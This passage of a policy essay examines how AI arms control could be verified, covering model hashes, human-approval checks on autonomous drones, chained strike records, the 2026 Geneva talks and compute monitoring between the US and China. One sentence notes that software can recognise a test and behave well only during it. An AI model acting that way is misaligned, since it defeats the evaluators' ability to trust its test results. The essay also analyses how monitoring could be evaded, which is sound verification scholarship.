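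Random variation also makes small alterations harder to detect. A reading of 1,100 stands out, but 1,010 could easily be chance, so the inspector needs many detectors or higher counts. In the 2013 paper, Glaser and colleagues simulated an unclassified test object and replaced its tungsten rings with lead. They set the test so that 5 percent of genuine objects would fail and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, the most effective statistical test missed the altered object less than 1 percent of the time.

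Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed that the method could compare real objects, according to Cosmos. Using it on warheads would require a neutron source that delivers the same dose every time, detectors kept at a controlled temperature, and old bubbles that look exactly like new ones. Secrecy also depends on the host's honesty, because the inspector can learn something from a total of 1,100 about how the fake differs from the reference. Even genuine warheads vary slightly, but the host can limit what this reveals by shuffling the detectors before anyone counts, so that the inspector can't tell which part of the warhead was different.

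The method can't verify that the reference is genuine. If the host used identical fakes for both items, every detector would read about 1,000. So the inspectors take the reference from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads for its own defence.

### What a fingerprint of an AI model can prove

Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. This is true, but the neutron measurements were used to identify an object that the treaty banned, not to predict anyone's behaviour. An AI model is easier to identify than a warhead, because matching hashes, or digital fingerprints, are enough to show that two model files are identical.

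Comparing hashes involves no random noise, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the model. But if an army uses an unmodified public model, the hash can still reveal which one, because anyone can download that model, calculate its hash and see that the two match. The army can prevent this by adding the same secret random number to both files before hashing them, which has a similar purpose to the random preloads.

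But a matching hash doesn't show how the model behaves. If an approved copy of the drone software mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, every identical copy will too. Behaviour also depends on settings outside the file, such as Lavender's threshold for marking someone as a target, which people can lower without changing the model. Comparing hashes is also too strict a test, because two models that behave in the same way will have different hashes if their files differ at all. Warhead inspectors, by contrast, can agree to ignore small manufacturing differences.

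The hash also doesn't show that the model is the one in use. In a warhead inspection, the neutrons pass through the warhead itself, but an army could show inspectors an approved file and run a different one on its drones. Inspectors could pick drones at random and read their memory with equipment that both sides had examined, as happened with the INF neutron detectors. To rule out later changes, they would need hardware that the army can't tamper with and that reports which model it has loaded each time it runs. Researchers also hope to use such hardware to monitor data centres.

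The trusted reference item is the hardest part to replace. Inspectors could take a model from a randomly chosen drone, as they would take a warhead from a deployed missile. This would be good evidence of what the army really uses, but it wouldn't show that the model follows a rule, such as never selecting a target without an officer's approval. To show that, both sides would have to test and accept a complete system, including its settings, as the reference. Inspectors could then use the hash to link each drone's model to the tested one, but they would have to check the settings separately.

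Testing the reference brings back the original trade-off, because someone has to examine a secret system. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a state is complying, provided that both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. The third party might run the tests on a sealed computer that reveals only a pass or a fail. The computer would then be an information barrier, and both sides would have the same doubts about it as about the box with the green light.

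Even a properly run test would have limits. If the system made no forbidden choices in 10,000 independent test scenes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. That bound would apply only to scenes like those in the test. Developers can also write software that recognises a test and behaves well during it, which isn't possible with a warhead. And the two sides would need a new reference after every software update.

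Daley points out that a zero-knowledge method can limit what an inspection reveals, but governments still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. For now, fingerprints are best suited to rules that require software to stay the same. For example, two nuclear-armed states could agree to tell each other about any change to the program in the device that accepts their launch codes. The program could be small and rarely updated, and inspectors could compare its hash with last year's without learning how it works.

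## Checking human control of autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many governments want people to keep control of such weapons, and the simplest rule would require an officer to approve each strike. Inspectors would find compliance harder to check than the number of warheads in a missile canister, because the same weapon can be used with an officer's approval one day and without it the next.

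### One drone with two modes

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that, depending on the mission, the same drone may attack only when a person authorises it or leave the decision to its AI. The camera, computer and explosive are the same in both modes. The difference could be a single software setting that controls whether the drone waits for an operator's message before it dives, so an inspector could measure and X-ray the drone without learning which mode the army intends to use.

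Reading the software would show whether both modes exist. But in *AI Verification*, a CSET paper on checking compliance with AI arms control, Mittelsteadt (2021) warns that a military could change the code immediately after an inspection.

Inspecting a few drones also reveals little about a large fleet. If an army has 1,000 drones and has secretly altered 50, an inspector who picks 20 at random has a 35 percent chance of finding none of the altered ones. If the army has altered only five, the chance is 90 percent. Larger samples would help, but a cheating army may not have altered any drones yet. It can keep the altered software on a server and install it across the fleet when a war starts. It would have a strong reason to install it then, because enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval can't attack without the link.

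### Inspecting only the part that fires

Experts have often assumed that an inspector would need to read all of a drone's software, since any unread part could hide an AI that controls the weapon. No military is likely to allow that much access. Mittelsteadt proposes dividing the system into "verification zones", which inspectors can examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors assume that every closed zone contains AI.

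On a drone, the system that releases the weapon would be open to inspection, while the operating system and fuel management could stay closed. The inspector traces every route a command can take to the release system, and the drone fails the inspection if any route starts in a closed zone. Engineers could make this easier by sending all commands through one checkpoint, a short program that accepts target coordinates from the navigation AI but accepts "fire" only from the operator. An inspector could understand the checkpoint even if nobody can explain the AI. This arrangement limits collateral information, which is whatever the inspector learns beyond whether the army is keeping the rule.

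A successful inspection would prove that, on that day, nothing in the closed parts of this drone could fire its weapon. But the operator's command comes from a ground station, and software there could send "fire" without anyone pressing a button. The open zone would therefore have to extend to the operator's controls. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many current systems are too interconnected to divide up easily, that a checkpoint could slow them down, and that openness would increase the risk of cyberattack. Armies would probably have to wait for new drones designed for inspection.

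He also suggests a less intrusive first check, looking for AI chips. If the release system has no AI chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. But ordinary processors can run AI too, and Mittelsteadt concedes that they may be enough for small drones, which are the drones an army can most easily afford in large numbers.

### Hashes and stray radiation

To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the code they approved. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the drone that occasionally hashes the code and broadcasts the result to an observer. If the device reported the hash correctly, the observer could tell whether the stored code had changed.

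Inspectors could hash the whole system or only the verification zone. Hashing only the zone seems more practical, because the army could improve its navigation AI every month without changing the hash. Neither hash would reveal how the army used the drone, though. If the approved code contains both modes, the hash is the same whichever one an operator chooses in flight.

Mittelsteadt's other method comes closer to observing use. Running computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation, known as Van Eck radiation, in patterns that depend on the code. After an inspection, a sensor on the drone would record the patterns that the approved software normally produces, then alert inspectors if it detected an unfamiliar one. The sensor wouldn't need access to the code, and the signals from a complex system would be too garbled to reveal its algorithms. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's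 research agency, a nearly identical technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time.

The sensor responds to running code, whereas a hash covers stored code. If inspectors trained the sensor only on flights with human approval, a switch to the autonomous mode might produce an unfamiliar pattern even though nobody had changed the code. Nobody has shown that this works on a military drone. Worn circuits, power lines and jamming equipment all affect the readings, and an AI model that processes varied data may produce patterns that differ widely.

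False alarms could also be a serious problem. If 1,000 drones each fly ten hours a week, and each drone's sensor gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, inspectors would have to investigate ten false alarms every week. In a war, they couldn't investigate any of them quickly. A drone that kept broadcasting its hash or sensor readings would also help the enemy find it.

### A record of each decision

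In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep tamper-evident records of the human decisions behind attacks. An army would then have to prove only that a person decided on a particular attack, not that the weapon cannot act alone.

A record might contain the time, the drone's serial number, a hash of its software, the picture the officer saw, the officer's digital signature on the approval, and the time of the attack. The army would keep the records secret. It would hash each record together with the hash of the one before, so that the records form a chain. Every night it would deposit only the latest hash with an international body.

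A toy version shows how the chain exposes changes. Each record is a single number, the seconds between the software's alert and the officer's approval. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new number and dividing by 997. The chain starts at 500.

| Strike | Seconds to approve | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 31 × 500 + 48 = 15,548 | 593 |
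| 2 | 4 | 31 × 593 + 4 = 18,387 | 441 |
| 3 | 35 | 31 × 441 + 35 = 13,706 | 745 |

That night the army deposits 745. A year later, journalists ask about the second strike, and someone changes its recorded time from 4 seconds to 40. The second hash becomes 477 and the third becomes 864, which doesn't match the deposited 745. A forger could defeat this toy hash function because it has only 997 possible results, but a good modern one has so many that finding a false record with the right hash is practically impossible.

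The army could also answer a question about one strike without opening its whole archive. If it hashed each record before adding it to the chain, it could hand over the record of the second strike and only the hashes of the others.

From that record, an inspector could confirm that nobody had altered it since the night of the deposit, and that someone with the officer's signing key had approved the strike. The inspector could also see which software version the army had recorded and, if the clocks were honest, that the approval came before the attack. Other important facts would remain uncertain:

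- The army may have left some strikes out of the log. Outside evidence can help here. If a bystander filmed an explosion, the inspector could ask for the matching record, and the army couldn't add one to a chain it had already deposited.
- The drone may not have waited for approval. A loitering munition destroys its own computer when it hits the target. The ground station's log would survive, but it only shows that the operator sent an approval, and the drone might have attacked anyway.
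- The officer may not have considered the decision. Four seconds looks bad, but the officer might have been watching the vehicle for an hour before the alert. Another officer might have spent the 48 seconds before the first approval looking at something else.

Many records together show more about whether officers are checking the software's recommendations than any single record does. Suppose tests show that one in 50 recommendations is wrong, and an officer approves 500 in a row. The officer has probably approved about ten wrong ones. This doesn't show which strikes were mistakes, but it's good evidence that the officer's review caught few errors. An inspector could learn this from the totals, without seeing any pictures or locations.

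### Rules based on behaviour

Because human approval is so hard to check, regulators could focus on something else. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to labels such as "human-in-the-loop" because the labels don't describe how systems behave in practice. They also argue that neither "meaningful human control", a phrase common among humanitarian campaigners, nor the Pentagon's "appropriate human judgment" has measurable criteria.

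They would require extra oversight for any system that meets two criteria. Machine learning has to be necessary for the system to function and bring risks specific to AI, such as failure in unfamiliar terrain. It also has to contribute to decisions about using force, "with or without human oversight".

Those last words avoid the problem of the two modes. A drone that uses machine learning to pick targets would need extra oversight in both, so nobody has to establish which mode the army used. Software that only recommends targets would need extra oversight too. But the criteria don't guarantee that a person approves anything. They also seem to leave out the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat the Harpy as a conventional weapon because its tracking is simple and predictable, even though it can attack without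 an operator's approval.

The researchers call their criteria behaviour-based, but an outsider can't observe either of them. Someone who sees a drone hit a truck can't tell whether a neural network or a pilot chose the truck. Governments would have to declare which of their systems qualify, or let inspectors look inside them.

Other limits would be easier to observe from outside. In Geneva, governments in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) were discussing a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), that suggests limiting how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make. If a government declared that a drone stays within ten kilometres of its launch site and shuts down after an hour, a neighbour with radar could check both claims without seeing any code. The drone could still choose every target within those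 limits, so the rule would reduce the harm autonomy can do but would not show who made the decisions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Autonomous weapons could not attack a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed, since it might be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Photographs of a burnt-out bus would be evidence of a violation, but the army could reply that a pilot, not an autonomous weapon, had chosen the target.

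The definition of an autonomous weapon could make that reply less useful. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. A drone with an unused autonomous mode would therefore presumably count. If a treaty limited every use of such drones to attacks on tanks and similar objects, investigators wouldn't need to find out who had chosen the bus. But armies would probably refuse a limit that applied even when a pilot was in full control.

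### National legal reviews

Most states already have to check the legality of a new weapon themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting the victims of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

For an autonomous drone, lawyers and engineers would have to ask how well it distinguishes tanks from buses, what terrain they tested it in, and whether its operators can predict what it will do. They might approve it only for use at sea, or only with an operator confirming each target. Mexico told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that reviews are needed to identify such conditions in advance, according to another United Nations transcript.

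Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the results, and governments rarely do. One of the few public reviews is a US Army lawyer's 1990 memorandum on sniper ammunition, which the United States produced as a matter of policy because it hasn't ratified the protocol. There's also no public register of reviews, so outsiders can't work out what share of new weapons were reviewed.

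Software is also much harder to review than ammunition, because it can change after lawyers approve it. The December 2025 draft would have states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively. The word is reasonable if it spares lawyers from reviewing a new map display. But the size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs a review, because a programmer might be able to remove the human approval step by changing one line of code.

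A government could safely publish the date of a review, the type of weapon and any conditions, such as "operator must confirm each target". If the army ignored a condition, a soldier could contradict the published account.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) regulates weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 its expert group, chaired by the Netherlands, drafted elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

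The December 2025 draft does not provide for inspections or require states to report to other countries. It encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It would also require them to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. A government could meet this requirement by reporting only to its own defence minister.

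The talks dealt with records of decisions indirectly, through language on traceability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained in early 2026 that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July the draft again required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged governments to keep this requirement. A traceability requirement could be a legal basis for chained strike records, but a state could also satisfy it with logs that no outsider ever sees.

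The ICRC proposed two additions, both about targets rather than verification. On 4 September, Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and that references to human control shouldn't mean constant direct control. Inspectors could compare hashes without seeing source code, but they would need to see the code to examine a verification zone.

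The expert group adopted its report that night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations. The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was to decide whether to start them.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority backed the proposal early in the week and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

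The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and it had earlier called for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The states that wanted a treaty replied that those laws weren't written for automated targeting decisions. A new treaty might not settle this legal disagreement, but anyone applying either side's position to a particular strike would need to know how armies use the weapons.

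In Løvold's account, the text by Thursday evening contained "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates had a version with the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed.

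The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledging that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The less hopeful view seems more accurate, because any state can still block a binding text in 2028, just as Russia and the United States could in 2026. In these accounts of the conference, delegates argued about whether to write binding rules and said little about how anyone would check compliance.

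The public could follow only part of the process. Nobody had yet published the text of the September agreement when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak.

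Delegates then moved off camera and worked on the final wording in private. Most of what is known about who objected to which words therefore comes from reporters and from delegates talking in corridors. Løvold also works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result matches those of Jurist and ABC News.

### Whether an unverified treaty would matter

Mittelsteadt argues that AI arms control is ineffective without verification. He uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. None of the methods for checking human approval meets that standard. An army could switch a fleet to autonomous mode overnight, and its enemy might not find out until it was attacked.

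An unverified treaty could also put more pressure on some countries than on others. Israeli officers told an Israeli journalist how little time they spent approving targets, and he could publish it. Officers in a country without a free press would have much more trouble getting such a story out, so their government could sign the treaty with less fear of exposure. This gives a state a good reason not to join if it expects to be the only one caught breaking the treaty.

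But verification can be useful without meeting Nitze's standard. Mittelsteadt adds that it can discourage cheating just by making would-be cheats unsure they would escape detection. A human-control rule is also partly meant to protect civilians, and evidence that arrives months after a strike can still lead to a trial or a change in procedure.

Older treaties offer some support for relying on norms. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have not adopted such lasers as a common weapon, though they may not have wanted them much. Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison because armies find them useful. The 1997 treaty banning them has no routine inspections either, yet its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia.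 The norm did not keep them in the treaty, but they left openly instead of cheating, so their neighbours knew what to expect.

Battlefield evidence is much better for mines than for autonomous weapons. A mine in the ground shows that someone laid it, whereas a wrecked drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its last attack. An opponent who captures an intact drone might find an autonomous mode in its memory, which would prove that the mode existed but not that anyone had used it. If the same type of drone kept hitting moving vehicles in places where jamming had cut every radio link, that would be stronger evidence of autonomy. Even then, an officer might have picked out those vehicles before the link failed. The chair in Geneva distinguished between a particular formation that an officer has identified and a class of targets from which the weapon selects, but a burnt vehicle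 doesn't show which of the two was attacked.

Leaks can reveal some of what the wreckage and the records leave out, such as what an officer checked before approving a target. Strike records could show whether the checks described by one officer were typical.

So an unverified treaty would still have some use. It would give military lawyers a reason to reject some designs and engineers a reason to build in an approval step, and it would make leaks more damaging to governments that ignored it. But no government should plan its defence on the assumption that an enemy's drones will need human approval to strike. If the expert group can't agree on inspections by 2028, it could still ask states to keep chained strike records and deposit the hashes, and decide later who may open the records. States would need to keep them from the start because an army can't create trustworthy records years after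 a war, though it can decide then to release those it has.

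## Monitoring computing power under a US–China agreement

Researchers who design AI agreements for rival states often start with computing power, because training a leading AI model is hard to hide. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Military use of AI is much easier to conceal, since officers can switch a drone to its autonomous mode in a moment and outsiders may never find out.

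In Daley's deliberately demanding example, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. These runs stay legal as long as the other side can monitor them, so each government gets warning of what its rival is building and neither has to stop. Companies keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint secretariat compares the records with chip counts and asks for access to a site if the evidence suggests a violation.

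Daley thinks both governments might want such an agreement if they expect the race to continue and doubt that a short lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join. He assumes that the two share an interest in warning and doesn't try to prove it.

### The size of a declared run

A US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out. Suppose the agreement uses the same threshold, and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. In 100 days, one chip does

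4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days or 58,000 chips for 50 days, which is about 69 million chip-hours either way. Older chips are slower, so inspectors have to record the type of each chip as well as the number. The same run would take about 93,000 of Nvidia's A100s for 100 days if they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed.

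### Counting chips and finding data centres

The simplest check is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

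Chips could later report their own locations by answering timed signals from trusted servers. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs more secure chips than those now in use.

A government might also have undeclared data centres. Satellites can spot large buildings with large power supplies, but there may be no such building to find, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret sites. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few factories to watch.

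Following the chips means comparing the number a country has received with the number inspectors can account for. Suppose factory records show that a country has received a million chips, inspectors find 985,000, and the owners can prove that they scrapped 5,000. The missing 10,000 chips would take 289 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, while 30,000 would take 97 days. The method depends on an accurate starting count, which is difficult to get for chips that were sold before the agreement or smuggled. Inspectors would also need access to factories in China and to factories in other countries that supply either side.

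### Recording what the chips do

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for an undeclared run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which each data centre keeps a register of the work its chips do. The verifier confirms enough entries to show that the remaining chip-hours couldn't have been used for a violation.

A data centre with 50,000 chips has 120 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the verifier confirms that 80 million went on permitted work, the other 40 million are too few for an undeclared run, which would take about 70 million. But two such sites would have 80 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country. A country with a million chips has 2.4 billion chip-hours in 100 days, and an undeclared run would take 2.9 percent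 of them. Over a year it would take 0.8 percent, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99 percent of the country's chip time.

The verifier can check a sample of that work instead of repeating all of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a verifier can start from one saved copy, process the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next copy. Suppose the register consists of equal-sized entries and a cheat has falsified 2.9 percent of them. A verifier who re-runs 100 entries at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. If the cheat spreads the run over a year, a smaller share of the entries is false, and the verifier needs about 380 for the same chance. Either sample takes little computing compared with the original work, but the verifier catches the cheat only if a false entry fails when re-run.

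Checking a computation by rerunning it is difficult because AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in rounding can change the result. A verifier who tolerates these differences gives a dishonest operator some room to hide other work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this problem for inference, the use of a finished model. The operator records extra details of how the chips did the calculation, so the verifier can reproduce it exactly and get a pass or fail. For training, *OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is difficult in systems built for speed. Its method compares gradients, which training uses to adjust a model, and allows a measured margin for harmless differences.

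Other checks use signals from the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 labelled records, covering over 100 hours, to teach software to recognise training from these signals. Kimpson and colleagues warn that the operator controls the chips that produce the signals, and that existing classifiers become less accurate when an operator disguises the work.

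A power meter outside the chips avoids that problem. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that such a meter couldn't rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case this was 116 percent, so the meter excluded almost nothing. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips run some number formats faster than others. An adversarial schedule of work that used the expected amount of energy could hide at least 41 percent. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, and other restrictions applied, the limit fell to 5.9 percent.

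In a data centre with 100,000 of the chips from the calculation above, 41 percent is equivalent to 41,000 chips, more than enough for an undeclared run in 100 days, while 5.9 percent is equivalent to 5,900 chips, enough for about a fifth of a run. The researchers took their measurements on A100s and assumed a perfect meter, so real results would differ.

### Confirming work without reading it

Re-running part of a training run requires the model, the code and the data, which are what the developer most wants to keep secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified data center" for doing this. Both governments would check its building, hardware and software. The inspected side would send in encrypted records, the center's computers would re-run a sample, and the other side would receive only the result.

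This is the information barrier from warhead inspection on a larger scale, and the two governments would have the same trouble trusting the device. Scher and Thiergart call it a tall order. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system meant to work without any chip that both sides have to trust. Several computers would repeat the same calculation, and the two sides would compare the results and physically monitor the equipment. If each side supplied some of the computers, for example, a rigged machine would escape notice only if the other side's machine gave the same wrong answer.

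### Six layers and how ready they are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say verifiers must check that declared work followed the rules and that nobody did undeclared work at known or hidden sites. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence, any one of which could verify compliance if fully implemented. Using several would protect against the failure of one.

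| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | States may be able to defeat them, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to build suitable taps and the software to analyse the data |
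| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computation, and secure computers re-run samples | Needs new sensors, trusted computers and ways to recognise faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
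| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The monitoring layers that rely on people could start soonest. If each staff member who knew about an illegal run independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent with 200 such staff and 18 percent with 20. Military engineers are also less likely to report anything if they could go to prison for it, as the Israeli officers who described targeting software now might.

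Most of the technical layers need years of work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. MIRI warned in March 2026 that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would use network taps to fingerprint the data entering and leaving a data centre. The device wouldn't help with undeclared sites.

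Some parts may be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could, in under two years, design and test one version of a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, then add it to existing chips. They also liked the idea of limiting connections between chips to make violations impractical, instead of detecting them. Inspectors would allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow connections to anything outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to support a large training run efficiently. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

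The two overviews differ on how soon states could verify an agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are probably verifiable even if governments need them very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The difference seems to come mostly from Harack and colleagues' assumption that a treaty may have to cover very sensitive work, where governments would be least willing to give inspectors physical access.

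### Why the method misses most military use

Running a trained model can take very little compute. Suppose drone software needs 10^12 operations to check one video frame for vehicles, and each drone sends 30 frames a second. One of the chips above could process video from 13 drones, and five chips could handle 66. In 100 days, the five chips would do about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 1/5,800 of the threshold.

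Scoring people takes even less computing power. If Lavender scored each of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and each score took a billion operations, a single chip could have scored everyone in under six seconds.

Even heavy military use of language models takes little computing power compared with a large training run. The Pentagon reported that use of the models in Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day. If each token took 10^12 operations, about 580 chips could have handled the peak. Under the agreement, Chinese officials might learn that an American company had trained a new version of Claude, but not whether military officers used it to rank targets or summarise supply reports.

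Militaries can also adapt existing models without a large training run. The Chinese military researchers who trained small models on the outputs of American ones wouldn't have had to declare anything under this agreement. Lowering the threshold enough to include such work would also cover universities and many companies. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller ones alone.

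Daley also treats the threshold as a warning indicator, not a measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations, and some models become more capable without a new training run when they are given more computing time to reason about each question. An agreement's threshold might therefore have to change within a few years.

### Classified data centres

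Both armed forces would probably want an exemption for classified sites, but Harack and colleagues design verification that could cover them. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to include it. They combine narrow-purpose verification hardware inside data centres with the mutually verified data centre described above. At a classified site, the military's own guards could control the building while the hardware recorded the chips' work in encrypted form. The rival government would learn whether the work stayed within the threshold without any foreign inspector reading the data.

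The secret facility would still contain hardware that a rival had helped to design. The host could examine a copy first, as the Soviets did with American neutron detectors, but this would help less here because a detector is much simpler than equipment that processes a data centre's traffic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the Harack report, doubts that tools from industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. Governments would probably have to pay for better ones.

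Daley notes that even encrypted records might show monitors how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. The Oxford report recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would help by letting inspectors count chips without seeing unrelated military equipment.

An unlimited exemption would ruin the agreement, because each government could move the runs it wanted to hide to a military site, and those are the runs its rival would most like to know about. A capped exemption would do much less damage. If each country could exempt 5,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations on those chips would take 579 days. With 30,000 exempt chips, it would take only 97 days. Inspectors would count the chips going into exempt sites and make sure no others disappeared, but they wouldn't ask what the exempt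 chips did.

The cap would have to apply to the whole country, since developers can train one model across several sites. It would also have to limit total computing capacity, or each new generation of faster chips would make the exemption larger.

A national cap on the number of chips a government can keep private would avoid some arguments about what counts as military, because it would matter much less which chips the government chose. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, so an exemption for military-owned buildings wouldn't cover it. An exemption for military purposes would cover it, but a government could then exempt half a commercial data centre by giving its owner a defence contract. The cap wouldn't give anyone information about targeting software, though, since 5,000 chips could run a great deal of it.

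### Whether compute tracks risk better in military AI

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on compute may suit military AI better than AI in general, because compute and risk may be especially strongly correlated in military applications. If so, a rule for military systems alone could reduce the danger without burdening civilian companies. They present this as an untested hypothesis and call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

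The known cases of AI targeting mostly weaken the case for monitoring computing power. The officers who described Lavender blamed loose definitions, a changing threshold and very short reviews, none of which requires computing power. A startup spent $120,000 training the drone-video model that helped launch Project Maven. The Harpy could attack radars without an operator's approval in the late 1980s. More computing power might even make some systems safer if it produced a model that mistook fewer tractors for rocket launchers, though officers might then check its suggestions less carefully.

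The hypothesis is more plausible for strategic planning and cyber operations, where a military would want the most capable general models, which usually require large training runs. But in the crisis simulations by Xu and colleagues, better reasoning didn't remove the dangerous behaviour, though this isn't evidence that more compute increases it. Also, a commercial company normally does the training before any army is involved, so a rule that covered only military compute would miss it. Extending the rule to include that training would affect the civilian industry that Fujimoto and Benz hoped to spare.

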